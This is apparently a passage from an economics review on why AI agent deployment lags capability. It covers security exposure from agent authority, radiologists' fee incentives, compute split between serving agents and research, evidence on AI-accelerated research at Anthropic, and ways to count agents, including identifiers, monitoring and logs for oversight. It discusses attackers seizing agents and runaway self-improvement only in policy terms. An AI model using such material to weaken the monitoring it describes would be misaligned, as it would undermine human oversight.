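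The two-period model also assumes that a firm cannot pay the set-up cost again to get the full benefit of a new model. If the insurer in the earlier example could rebuild its system for another $10 million, buying now and rebuilding next year would leave it only $3 million worse off than waiting, however good next year's agent was, because the $7 million saved in the first year would offset most of the extra set-up cost. If today's agent saved more than $10 million in its first year, waiting could never be the best choice. Waiting therefore makes most sense for large projects that take a long time to pay for themselves, and little sense for a programmer who can install a coding agent in minutes.

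Tewari presents no new data, but cites a 2026 study by Gandhi and colleagues of how firms reacted to the launch of a popular AI assistant in late 2022. Firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut their investment, which Gandhi and colleagues attribute partly to the value of waiting. This evidence is only indirect, because it concerns investment, not the use of agents. A better test would compare firms whose systems can easily switch models with firms whose systems can't. If both groups deployed equally quickly in response to signs of faster progress, Tewari's explanation would be wrong. Tewari works at an investment firm that specialises in AI and business software, and discloses a possible financial interest in the subject.

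### More capable agents can do more damage

Even a firm that could switch models at no cost might hold back for security reasons. An agent that answers questions about refunds needs to read customers' accounts. A more capable agent that runs the whole complaints department also needs to make payments, change records and write to customers, so an attacker who takes control of it can do more harm. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) calls this combination of access and power to act "authority exposure".

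In Choi's model, a firm chooses how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on security (d):

profit = (θ + μ) × α − α²/2 − [α / (α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here θ is the AI's capability, μ is the firm's readiness to use it, and λ is how costly a breach would be. The first two terms are the benefits of deployment minus the growing cost of reorganising work. The fraction in square brackets is the probability of a breach, which rises with deployment and falls with security spending. The damage from a breach is λαθ. The crucial assumption is that this damage increases with θ because firms give more capable agents more authority and don't yet have the safeguards to limit it.

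If λθ is greater than 1, the firm should spend √(λθ) − 1 on security for each unit of deployment. Expected losses of √(λθ) per unit remain. After subtracting both costs, the best level of deployment is

α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

A small increase in capability raises the benefit of each unit of deployment at a rate of 1 and its security cost at a rate of √(λ/θ). While θ is below λ, the cost rises faster than the benefit, so the firm should deploy less as AI improves. Once θ passes λ, the benefit rises faster and deployment rises again.

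Choi illustrates this with IBM's 2024 figures for the average cost of a data breach. A λ of 1 corresponds to the global average of $4.88 million, so λ is 2.00 for health care (where the average breach costs $9.77 million), 1.25 for financial services and 0.71 for retail. The table shows the best level of deployment as an index without a natural unit.

| Capability (θ) | Retail | Financial services | Health care |
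|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.15 | 1.88 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2.29 | 1.76 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 1.84 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.08 | 2.13 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 1.68 |

In health care, deployment falls by a third as capability quadruples from 0.5 to 2. It doesn't return to its original level until capability reaches 4.5, nine times the starting value. In retail, where breaches cost less, deployment rises throughout.

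In the model, a firm may also be better off keeping an older AI system, because its profit rises and falls with its best level of deployment, which a better system can lower. A hospital's profit would fall from 1.13 to 0.50 if it replaced a system with a capability of 0.5 with one with a capability of 2. A bank would also lose slightly by upgrading, with profit falling from 1.76 to 1.69, but a new system with a capability of about 2.2 would justify the change. Choi calls this a "sandboxing trap". It doesn't depend on habit or switching costs, though competition from firms with better safeguards could push a firm to upgrade anyway.

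The differences between industries depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Deployment can fall only if λ is above 1, and Choi assigned a value of 1 to the average breach. If Choi had assigned it 0.5, health care would have had a λ of 1, and better AI would never reduce deployment in any of the three industries. Choi acknowledges that the scale determines the thresholds.

The link between capability and authority matters even more. If a firm gives each agent only the access its task requires, so that authority doesn't grow with capability, the effect disappears. If authority grows with the square of capability, deployment never recovers. With Choi's other parameters unchanged, even retailers would start cutting back on AI at a capability of about 0.7 and stop using it at about 4.4. No existing dataset shows which of these assumptions is closest to reality.

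Surveys support the idea that safeguards are lagging. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than necessary and only 22% applied access controls consistently. IBM found that 97% of organisations reporting AI-related security incidents lacked proper access controls for AI, although this figure excludes organisations that had no incidents. Neither survey shows that more capable agents receive more authority.

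The first survey also gives reason to doubt Choi's conclusion. The model describes a firm that weighs its possible losses carefully, but a firm that grants unnecessary privileges probably doesn't. Such a firm may deploy the more capable agent and accept a risk it hasn't measured. Even a careful firm may deploy too much from society's point of view, because customers and business partners bear part of the damage from a breach.

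Choi's explanation would fail for firms with weak safeguards and high potential losses if their deployment kept rising without slowing as AI models improved. A test would need separate measures of capability, authority and safeguards. It would also have to account for AI that helps firms detect attacks and enforce access controls, which Choi's model leaves out.

### When better AI replaces paid reviews

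In health care, the people who help decide how widely to use AI may lose income because of it. Medicare, the US public insurer, pays radiologists to interpret a scan and write a report. Radiologists save time and keep the full fee when AI prepares images or takes measurements, but they lose the fee if AI reads the scan without them.

Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik (2026), in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*, model this conflict. For each case in which AI is used, the provider's gain is

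gain = savings from AI assistance − profit per review × reviews lost

As AI improves, it saves a provider more but also replaces more of the provider's reviews. The savings come first because AI can assist while a professional still catches its mistakes, but it must be much more accurate to replace the professional's review. The provider's gain therefore rises at first and then falls. If the lost profit eventually exceeds the savings, the gain becomes negative, and providers who once supported AI oppose it.

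A public or private insurer decides what share of cases will use AI. It considers the value to patients, but providers also influence the decision through lobbying and advisory roles. The table uses the formulas and illustrative parameters from Fooken and colleagues, scaled so that a review costs $100, of which $50 is profit. Assistance can save the provider up to $25 per case. At a capability of 0, AI can assist with half of all reports and replace 16% of them.

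| Capability | Provider's gain per case | Best share of cases for patients | Actual share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 | 45% | 48% |
| 1 | −$4 | 48% | 46% |
| 2 | −$18 | 52% | 40% |
| 3 | −$24 | 55% | 39% |
| 4 | −$25 | 57% | 40% |

At first, providers push AI use slightly above the level that is best for patients. Once they start to lose money, actual use falls while the best level keeps rising. Use recovers a little in the last row, but the gap continues to widen until it levels off at about 17 percentage points. Rising use therefore doesn't prove that deployment is catching up with what AI could do for patients.

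These figures assume that an independent body decides how many human reviews patients need. If the insurer also decides this, it can keep providers' support by paying for unnecessary reviews. With the same parameters, it would typically require one extra review for every six cases, which would raise the use of AI by about three percentage points. Patients would still be worse off than with an independent body, because they would pay for the extra reviews through taxes and premiums.

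Some evidence suggests that professional bodies distinguish between the two kinds of AI. In comments to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2020, two American radiology organisations supported AI that assists radiologists but opposed AI that interprets scans without a physician's confirmation. Computer-aided detection, which assists radiologists in reading mammograms, spread after Medicare began paying for it in 2001, although large studies found that it didn't improve diagnostic accuracy.

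Income may not be why the radiology organisations favoured human review. They argued that AI's performance could vary between sites, which is a good reason for review if true. Fooken and colleagues don't claim to know anyone's motives. Medicare pays for an AI eye examination for diabetic retinopathy that needs no physician's review. This is consistent with the model if the examination mainly reaches people who would otherwise go unscreened, since providers then lose few paid reviews.

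The result depends on how insurers pay providers. If insurers pay a fixed amount per case, each extra review takes a professional's time but earns no fee, so providers would want too few reviews instead of too many. The gap can also narrow if AI spreads quickly to more complex cases, where it is less able to work alone and replaces fewer reviews.

Denmark offers a possible test, because doctors in its public hospitals receive salaries and don't lose a fee when AI reads an X-ray. If they opposed autonomous AI as strongly as American radiologists who are paid per review, and the AI was as capable and saved as much work in both countries, lost fees would be a poor explanation for the opposition. Choi's explanation can also predict low use of AI in hospitals, but the comparison would help to separate the two, because the damage from a security breach has little to do with how a hospital pays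 its radiologists.

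## Dividing compute between running agents and building better models

Companies that build AI use the same chips to run agents and to develop better models, so a chip running a customer's agent can't train next year's model at the same time. But customers' payments buy chips for research, and agents now do some of that research. More deployment can therefore either slow or speed up progress in capability. Models of adoption usually don't capture this, because they treat AI progress as happening outside the firms that adopt it.

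### Three uses for one stock of chips

The economist Li Gan sets out a simple model of the competition for chips in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) and uses it again in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). In the model, a company's total compute doubles every six months, and the company divides all of it among serving customers, capability research and safety research.

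Capability is an index, F, that runs from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning. At 1, it surpasses human scientists in every field. The index rises at this rate:

pace = φ(F) × (research share × total compute)^ε

Here φ(F) is the productivity of research, which grows tenfold as the index goes from 0 to 1 because better models help with research. The exponent ε determines how much extra compute speeds up research. Gan sets it at one half, so a company needs four times the research compute to double its pace. If half of the compute goes to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety, the index takes about 15 months to reach 0.5 and 18 months to reach 1.

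The table applies Gan's formulas to a company that raises the customers' share of its compute from 40% to 60%, keeps safety at 5% and takes the extra 20 percentage points from capability research. It assumes that each agent always needs the same amount of compute.

| | 40% to customers | 60% to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Share left for capability research | 55% | 35% |
| Agents at the start (index) | 100 | 150 |
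| Agents a year later (index) | 400 | 600 |
| Pace of research at a given date and capability (index) | 100 | 80 |
| Months until capability reaches 1 | 17.5 | 20.1 |

Moving 36% of research compute to running agents immediately increases the number of agents by half. The pace of research falls by only 20%, because it is proportional to the square root of research compute. Growth in total compute returns research compute to its previous level in about four months.

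The switch has no lasting effect on the growth rate of the number of agents, which remains fourfold a year. Customers get any given number of agents three and a half months earlier, and capability reaches 1 about two and a half months later. Someone with data only from the months around the switch would see deployment jump and research slow down, and could easily mistake the effects of a single decision for a trend.

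Gan assumed the power of one half rather than estimating it from data. The same switch would slow research by 36% if its pace rose in proportion to research compute, but by only 13% with a power of 0.3.

Competition also affects the split. In the model, three rival companies each put half of their compute into capability research because each wants to arrive first and bears only part of the risk it creates. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A rule binding all three to the research share that is best for them jointly, about 0.06% by Gan's formula, would lengthen the 18 months to 69. Cutting research compute more than 800-fold would therefore make the timeline less than four times as long. This is hard to believe as a forecast because it requires compute to keep doubling every six months for almost six years and the square-root relationship to hold at extremely low levels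 of research.

If companies in the model pause capability research, the number of agents can keep growing while their ability stays the same. The companies' compute keeps growing, so after two years they could run 16 times as many agents. But they could also return that compute to research. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had just stopped. Two years into a pause by both countries, it could secretly catch up in less than six months.

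### More kinds of task or more digital workers

In Gan's model, total compute grows at the same rate no matter how few customers a company serves. In practice, a company that turned customers away would have less money for chips. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation by AI could change the economy, includes a similar effect.

The economic model separates two ways of automating work. Training a more capable AI model lets AI do new kinds of tasks, which economists call the extensive margin. Running more copies of a model puts more "digital workers" on tasks AI can already do, which is the intensive margin. A company trains a model once and can then copy it freely, but each copy uses compute for as long as it works.

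On the extensive margin, the share of tasks AI can do rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better software. In an invented example, AI can do 10% of tasks now and could do all of them with 10,000 times as much effective compute in training. Each tenfold increase then adds 22.5 percentage points. On the intensive margin, the calculation is a division:

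digital workers on a task = compute spent on the task / compute one worker needs

Ten times as much compute for running agents therefore gives ten times as many workers.

Compute for training and compute for running agents can partly substitute for each other, because a model can partly make up for less training by doing more computation on each problem. In one of *GATE*'s examples, 100 times as much running compute makes up for a tenfold shortfall in training compute. Suppose a company has enough chips to run a million digital workers on a task if its model is fully trained for it. If the model had only a tenth of the necessary training compute, the same chips would support only 10,000 workers. Fully training the model would therefore let the company run 100 times as many workers on the same chips.

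This is the reverse of the trade-off in Gan's model, where moving chips into research always reduces the number of agents at first. *GATE* may exaggerate the benefit, because it assumes that the minimum compute needed to run an agent depends on the task and not on the size of the model, whereas larger models usually need more compute to run. The benefit is also limited to tasks near the edge of what AI can do, since extra training does not reduce the compute needed for tasks the model was already trained enough to do.

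*GATE* models a planner who divides compute between training and running models to maximize people's long-run consumption. Automation raises economic output, part of which pays for chips and for research on hardware and software. The new compute supports both better models and more AI workers. Better hardware helps only when someone buys new chips, but better software also makes every existing chip more useful. Rapid expansion raises the cost of each chip because suppliers can't increase production instantly.

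How the planner divides compute depends on how much tasks rely on one another. If a factory needs both designs and repairs, and AI can only do designs, running more AI designers soon adds little. The planner then has a reason to train a model that can do repairs. If AI's output could easily replace the work AI can't do, running more designers would be worth more.

Real companies have no such planner. A customer may be slow to approve an agent, and an AI company may put too much compute into research because it fears a rival. *GATE* is much more useful for showing how the two processes can reinforce each other than for predicting when they will.

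### How AI companies use their compute

Epoch AI estimates that three leading developers used less than a third of the world's AI computing power in 2025, counting the chips they use, whether or not they own them. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and Google rents out much of its compute or uses it outside its AI laboratory. Developers rarely disclose their chips, so the estimates are based partly on electricity capacity and spending. They are especially uncertain for Google DeepMind and Meta.

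The split inside each company matters more for the choice between agents and research. Gan collects several estimates, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Company and period | Share of compute spending |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 75% on research and development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% on research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% on research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | at most 38% on paying customers |
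| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 27% on paying customers |

OpenAI seems to have shifted spending towards running its models, while Anthropic probably shifted it towards research and its own use. The Anthropic figures come from the financial statements it filed before selling shares, so they are better evidence than an outside estimate. But they are only upper limits on the share spent on serving customers, and the true share could have changed by more or less than 11 percentage points.

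Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months over this period, so it would have grown about 2.8-fold in the nine months from the middle of 2025 to the middle of the first half of 2026. If both limits are close to the true shares, spending on serving paying customers doubled while all other compute spending more than tripled. The number of agents serving customers could therefore grow quickly even as their share of compute shrank.

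The other spending includes serving free users and running agents for Anthropic's staff. A count of customers' agents would miss the staff's agents, which may have the greatest effect on capability.

Companies may not be able to move all their chips freely between uses. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", but it also warns that it could be left with equipment that doesn't suit its needs. This affects Gan's question of whether compute for extra safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service now, while taking it from capability research reduces their service later, because it delays both better models and the day when research no longer needs its chips. If those chips can all serve customers, customers' share of compute would jump from 45% to 95% that day, and delaying the jump would deprive them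 of a lot of service. In that case, taking compute from customers does less harm in Gan's baseline. If research already takes more than about 64% of compute, taking it from research does less harm. Based on its accounts for 2026, Anthropic is above that threshold unless free users and internal use take up much of the remainder.

Chips are only part of what makes models better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Epoch AI estimated that in October 2025, OpenAI's chips for running models could do that many operations in about ten days. The comparison mixes two companies, but it suggests that the final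 training of a model uses a small part of a leading company's compute.

Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent if researchers use most of their compute to find better algorithms, by running experiments and training models they never release. A company that used half of its research chips to serve customers could still train a large model, but it would have tested fewer ideas for improving that model.

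Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The studies behind *GATE* found that the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months, a gain of 1.7- to 2.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates a gain of about sixfold a year. When better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to run models, they raise the number of agents that can run as well as their capability, so using compute for research can later make up for the agents it displaced.

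### Has AI sped up research at Anthropic?

If agents speed up research, a company that runs more of them internally may improve its models faster. The best evidence comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's research between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave METR data on compute and staffing, test results for unreleased models, and about 15 interviews with employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's internal capability index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's earlier figure was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic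 had not released.

The result depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports values from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and only 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The index also covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

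METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by about 20% without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. One could be nostalgebraist's explanation that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

So far, AI has mostly assisted people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to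 speed up its own development*. METR gave these estimates little weight because they came from casual polls and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The company was also preparing to sell shares, and investors may like the idea that its models are improving twice as fast. But METR reached its conclusions independently, and they surprised some forecasters. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

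*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from earlier in 2026, shows why such low forecasts seemed reasonable. It estimated that engineering had sped up by a factor of 1.6, but overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.2. The overall figure is lower because engineering is only one part of research labour, research also needs compute for experiments, and better algorithms account for only part of progress in AI, perhaps 60% to 80%.

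Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gives AI too much credit because it leaves out compute for experiments. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

When a company's researchers become more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to buy them more compute. Doubling labour alone would raise progress by only 46%, but doubling research compute as well would double it. By one calculation, allowing for this extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

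The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. If the company would have bought it anyway, Tadepalli's lower figure is fairer. Paying customers' maximum share of Anthropic's spending fell, which is consistent with his argument but doesn't show why the company spent more elsewhere.

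The formula also gives a reason to doubt the employees' estimates. If research compute stayed the same, twelve times as much labour would make progress almost four times as fast, which is well above METR's central estimate. Doubling the pace through labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour.

### The limits of parallel agents

Even within the research budget, agents compete for chips with the experiments they design. If agents do all the labour in Greenblatt's formula and each research chip can run either agents or experiments, progress is fastest when agents get 55% of the chips. Raising their share to 90% gives the company 64% more agents, but progress is a third slower because the agents spend much of their time waiting for results.

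Extra agents may also add little even when there are enough chips to run them. In *GATE*, running a model for longer or running many copies in parallel can replace only a limited amount of training. Past that limit, no number of copies can do a task that is too hard for the model. Epoch AI bases the limit on earlier work in which most single techniques could shift the balance between training and running compute by a factor of 10 to 100, and combinations rarely shifted it by more than a few factors of ten.

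If an agent has a 10% chance of solving a problem and each attempt is independent, ten agents have a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and 44 agents have a 99% chance. If the problem needs an idea that the model can't produce, running more copies doesn't help. Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes, so the gains from adding more usually run out sooner than they would with independent attempts.

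Naam argues more broadly that forecasts of runaway AI progress assume far too large a gain from adding agents. In an illustrative model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. Naam interprets experiments with teams of agents as showing that gains on hard problems are logarithmic or weaker, so each tenfold increase in agents adds no more than the one before. The table shows how much the assumed gain matters.

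| Assumed effect of adding agents | Output with 1,024 times as many agents |
|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues (×2.6 per doubling) | ×14,000 |
| Proportional | ×1,024 |
| Power of 0.5 | ×32 |
| Power of 0.2 | ×4 |
| Power of 0.1 | ×2 |

Naam also points to OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose 1.6-fold. That corresponds to a power of about 0.1, the bottom row. This is weak evidence about agents, because tokens grow faster than the number of agents when tasks get longer. The supply of chips may also have limited the number of experiments, and the extra tokens may have gone into designing better ones.

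OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, by running around 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours. Naam objects that the result shows how many agents worked on the problem, but not what the last 9,000 contributed. To find out, OpenAI would have to give the same problem to smaller groups of agents.

Defenders of the more optimistic assumptions can reply that Naam is measuring the wrong thing, because many agents can help a laboratory improve its models sooner even if no team of them ever has an idea that a single agent couldn't. He accepts that many agents can solve many separate problems faster, and much AI research consists of such problems, like speeding up a piece of code or testing 50 variations of a training method. Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay on his blog, doubts that the limits of teams matter much while the underlying models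 keep improving so steadily.

This reply explains how METR could find a large acceleration at Anthropic despite poor returns to parallel work on hard problems. Anthropic's agents improved while their number grew, so METR's result can't show how much of the acceleration came from having more agents.

Naam's main target, however, is the claim that the acceleration will feed itself. Better software lets the same chips run more agents, which can then find further improvements, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. In a common form of this model, which *GATE* also uses for research spending, the growth rate of software efficiency is

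growth rate = constant × labour^λ / efficiency^φ

The power λ measures the return to more labour, and φ here measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If efficiency doubles and the number of agents doubles with it, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ − φ). Progress speeds up only if λ is greater than φ. With φ at 0.3, a λ of 0.5 makes growth 15% faster after each doubling, while a λ of 0.1 makes it 13% slower.

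Agents can therefore speed up research substantially without setting off runaway progress. Naam tentatively estimates that the current feedback loop has a fifth to a tenth of the strength it would need to sustain itself. METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in that conclusion. Naam's estimate relies on experiments with today's models and few large teams. If future agents get better at dividing up a problem, λ would rise, and a company would have more reason to move chips from serving customers to running its own research agents.

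## Data that would decide the question

Estimates of AI capability and agent use are both rough, but two years of ordinary quarterly data would be enough to distinguish very different growth rates. It is harder to find measures of capability and deployment that can sensibly be compared.

### Why noise is not the main obstacle

Suppose researchers measure capability and deployment once a quarter for two years, which gives eight observations of each. Suppose also that a typical observation misses the trend by 0.3 in natural logarithms, or about 35%. The uncertainty in each growth rate is then

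standard error = scatter / √(sum of squared distances from the middle date)

The eight dates lie 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 years on either side of the middle, so the squared distances sum to 2.625, and the square root of that is 1.62. Dividing 0.3 by 1.62 gives a standard error of about 0.19 a year. The difference between two such growth rates has a standard error √2 times as large, or about 0.26 a year.

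In natural logarithms, the yearly growth rate is 2.30 for tenfold growth and 0.83 for 2.3-fold growth, a difference of about 1.5, which is more than five times the standard error. Eight quarters of data would be just enough to distinguish tenfold growth from sixfold. This calculation assumes that one quarter's error doesn't carry over into the next. Persistent errors would widen the margin of error, but it would have to be almost three times as wide to obscure the difference between tenfold and 2.3-fold growth.

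METR's latest estimate of growth in time horizons is tenfold, while agents per company grew 2.3-fold in Salesforce's index. More observations would confirm that these rates differ, but the difference doesn't show that capability is outgrowing deployment, because one series is measured in hours of human work and the other in agents that companies have set up.

### How a reworded question changed measured AI use

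Even results from a single survey can stop being comparable over time if its questions change. From September 2023 to October 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it began asking about "any of its business functions" instead. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the measured share of firms using AI jumped from about 10% to 17%, and attributes the jump to the new wording rather than a surge in use. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share then stayed between 17% and 20% until May 2026.

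If a jump of that size came halfway through an eight-quarter series, use would seem to grow 1.5-fold a year even if it hadn't grown at all. A larger sample wouldn't fix this. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses answered the survey between November 2025 and February 2026. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, while the new wording changed the result by seven points.

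The Census Bureau's new, broader question may still miss a lot of AI use. The main European survey lists eight AI technologies and asks whether firms use any of them for any business purpose. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for some purpose as use it for production. Assuming the same pattern in the United States, the St. Louis Fed calculates that 34% of US firms were using AI in early 2025, twice the share that the Census Bureau later measured with its broader question. The gap may arise because firms recall more uses when they see a list of technologies, or because the European pattern doesn't hold in the United States.

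Several early papers cited the low American figures as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms, although 35% to 40% of workers said they used it. The St. Louis Fed attributes most of that gap to the narrow question. In the survey with the new wording, 18% of firms used AI, but Bonney and colleagues put the share at 32% when they weight firms by number of employees.

### What a sound count of agents needs

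Counting agents requires a fixed rule for what one agent is. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical Claude agent that makes 17 copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, consults a service based on GPT and sends out a cluster of small Qwen agents. Someone could reasonably count one agent, 18 or many more.

Arbel and colleagues are concerned with legal liability. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI's actions to a responsible person, from "thick" identity, which picks out lasting units with coherent goals. They propose a new kind of company, run by AIs, owned by people and listed in a registry. The registry might help a court find the owner, but the number of such companies would be a poor guide to how much work agents do, just as the number of ordinary companies is a poor guide to employment.

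For measuring growth, keeping the same counting rule matters more than which rule is chosen. Arbel and colleagues note that the model Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents. If a firm switched from a single agent to a swarm of that size for the same job, a count that included sub-agents would rise about 100-fold. A better series would count the jobs people start, and would report sub-agents separately.

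The count also needs a known population. The Census Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses from nearly all US employers outside farming, so it can estimate what share of firms its answers represent. Only about a tenth of the sampled businesses respond, which could bias the result if those using AI are more likely to respond. A software company that counts its own customers' agents has complete records, but its customers are not sampled from the economy as a whole.

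"Active" needs a strict definition. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) points out that Microsoft's Copilot dashboard counts a user as active if they have taken one intentional action in 28 days. Young, a consultant, also cites data from the workplace monitoring company ActivTrak, in which 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or under 24 minutes of a 40-hour week. Time spent in the tool is a worse guide for agents, which can keep running while their user does something else, so a count should record the agents' own running hours and the tasks they complete.

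Young proposes using a company's logs to sort groups of employees into five stages, from first noticing a tool to depending on it. So far the method has worked only on simulated employees, and Young accepts that its thresholds still need testing against real outcomes.

Finally, a sound series would record which model did the work and how long the work would have taken a skilled person. Researchers could then compare the length of the tasks firms delegate with the time horizon of the model they use, since both would be in hours of human work. Time horizon is only one measure of capability, so this comparison wouldn't provide a general scale.

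### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to learn where agents are working and for whom. An agent identifier is a label on an agent's actions, such as a line of text in each request it sends to a bank's software. The label can show the agent's underlying model, the tools it can use and whether a person or another agent started it. Real-time monitoring checks for problems as the agent works and doesn't require anyone to store its activity. Activity logs record the agent's inputs and outputs for later study.

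The main purpose of these measures is to hold people accountable for what their agents do, but they could also supply much of the data for a sound count. Identifiers could distinguish agents from people and connect sub-agents to the job they belong to. Logs could show how many hours agents run and how many tasks they complete. Monitoring would add little to a count unless someone kept the totals.

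The gaps are serious, however. People can run open models on their own hardware, where no AI company sees the activity. An agent can also operate a website as a person would, without a label. Chan and colleagues suggest that online services could turn away unlabelled agents and that cloud companies could ask their largest customers for proof of labelling. They warn that this would give a few companies a great deal of information about everyone else, and call for more research before such measures become compulsory.

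*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) publishes "agent cards" on the technical and safety features of deployed agents, but it catalogues products and does not count how many agents are running.

### Counting the tools that agents use

Outsiders can already see many of the tools that developers publish for agents. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied 177,436 tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to other software. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and the Smithery registry for servers, the small programs that contain these tools, and used a language model to discard entries that weren't real servers, which left 19,388. The model also sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or act on the outside world, for example by editing a file or sending a payment. Human experts agreed with 81% of its labels.

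Stein could match 3,854 of the servers to download records. Their monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, a growth rate of more than 100-fold a year. Tools that act made up 27% of downloads in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. About 90% of server downloads were for software and other IT work.

Growth in downloads is weak evidence of growth in the number of agents. The protocol was only two months old in January 2025, so much of the increase may reflect a new standard spreading from almost no use. Downloads also measure installations rather than use, and an agent may use an installed tool many times or never. Developers who set up a new virtual machine may download the same server again, while companies that host their own copies don't appear in the data. Stein thinks the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out.

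The shift towards tools that act is better evidence, because overcounting every type of download equally wouldn't change the shares. This shift suggests that agents are increasingly making changes as well as looking things up. But the fastest growth was in general tools, such as those that control a web browser, and it is hard to tell from these what job an agent is doing. The method will also stop working if agents start to write their own tools as they need them. The share of new servers with signs of AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

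Published tools may be more useful as an early sign of where agents will spread. An unofficial connection to Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into its app and eight months before OpenAI did.

### What usage records can and can't show

AI companies' own records come closer to measuring work. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. But when customers build their own agents on its models, Anthropic sees only separate requests. It can't reliably link them into sessions or tell whether a person checks the result afterwards.

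A changing group of users can also distort the trend. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, so newcomers with smaller jobs may explain part of the fall. Following the same users over time would show whether they changed how they used the agent.

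*A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) shows how much a company can publish without revealing what its users wrote. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues released a record of all 6.12 billion requests that one platform for running AI models handled in a year. For each request, the record gives the time, the model, the number of tokens and an anonymous code for the user. It covers 314,970 users, contains no prompts and doesn't mark sessions. They reconstruct likely sessions by checking whether an earlier request and its answer would fit inside a later request from the same user to the same model.

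This can't show whether a "user" is a person, an agent or an app with thousands of customers. The platform is also a poor guide to the whole market. Its daily requests peaked in late summer and autumn 2025 and then declined into early 2026, while AI use elsewhere grew rapidly.

### Model age and the adoption lag

Part of the adoption lag comes from firms using old models, and part comes from firms not giving models work they can already do.

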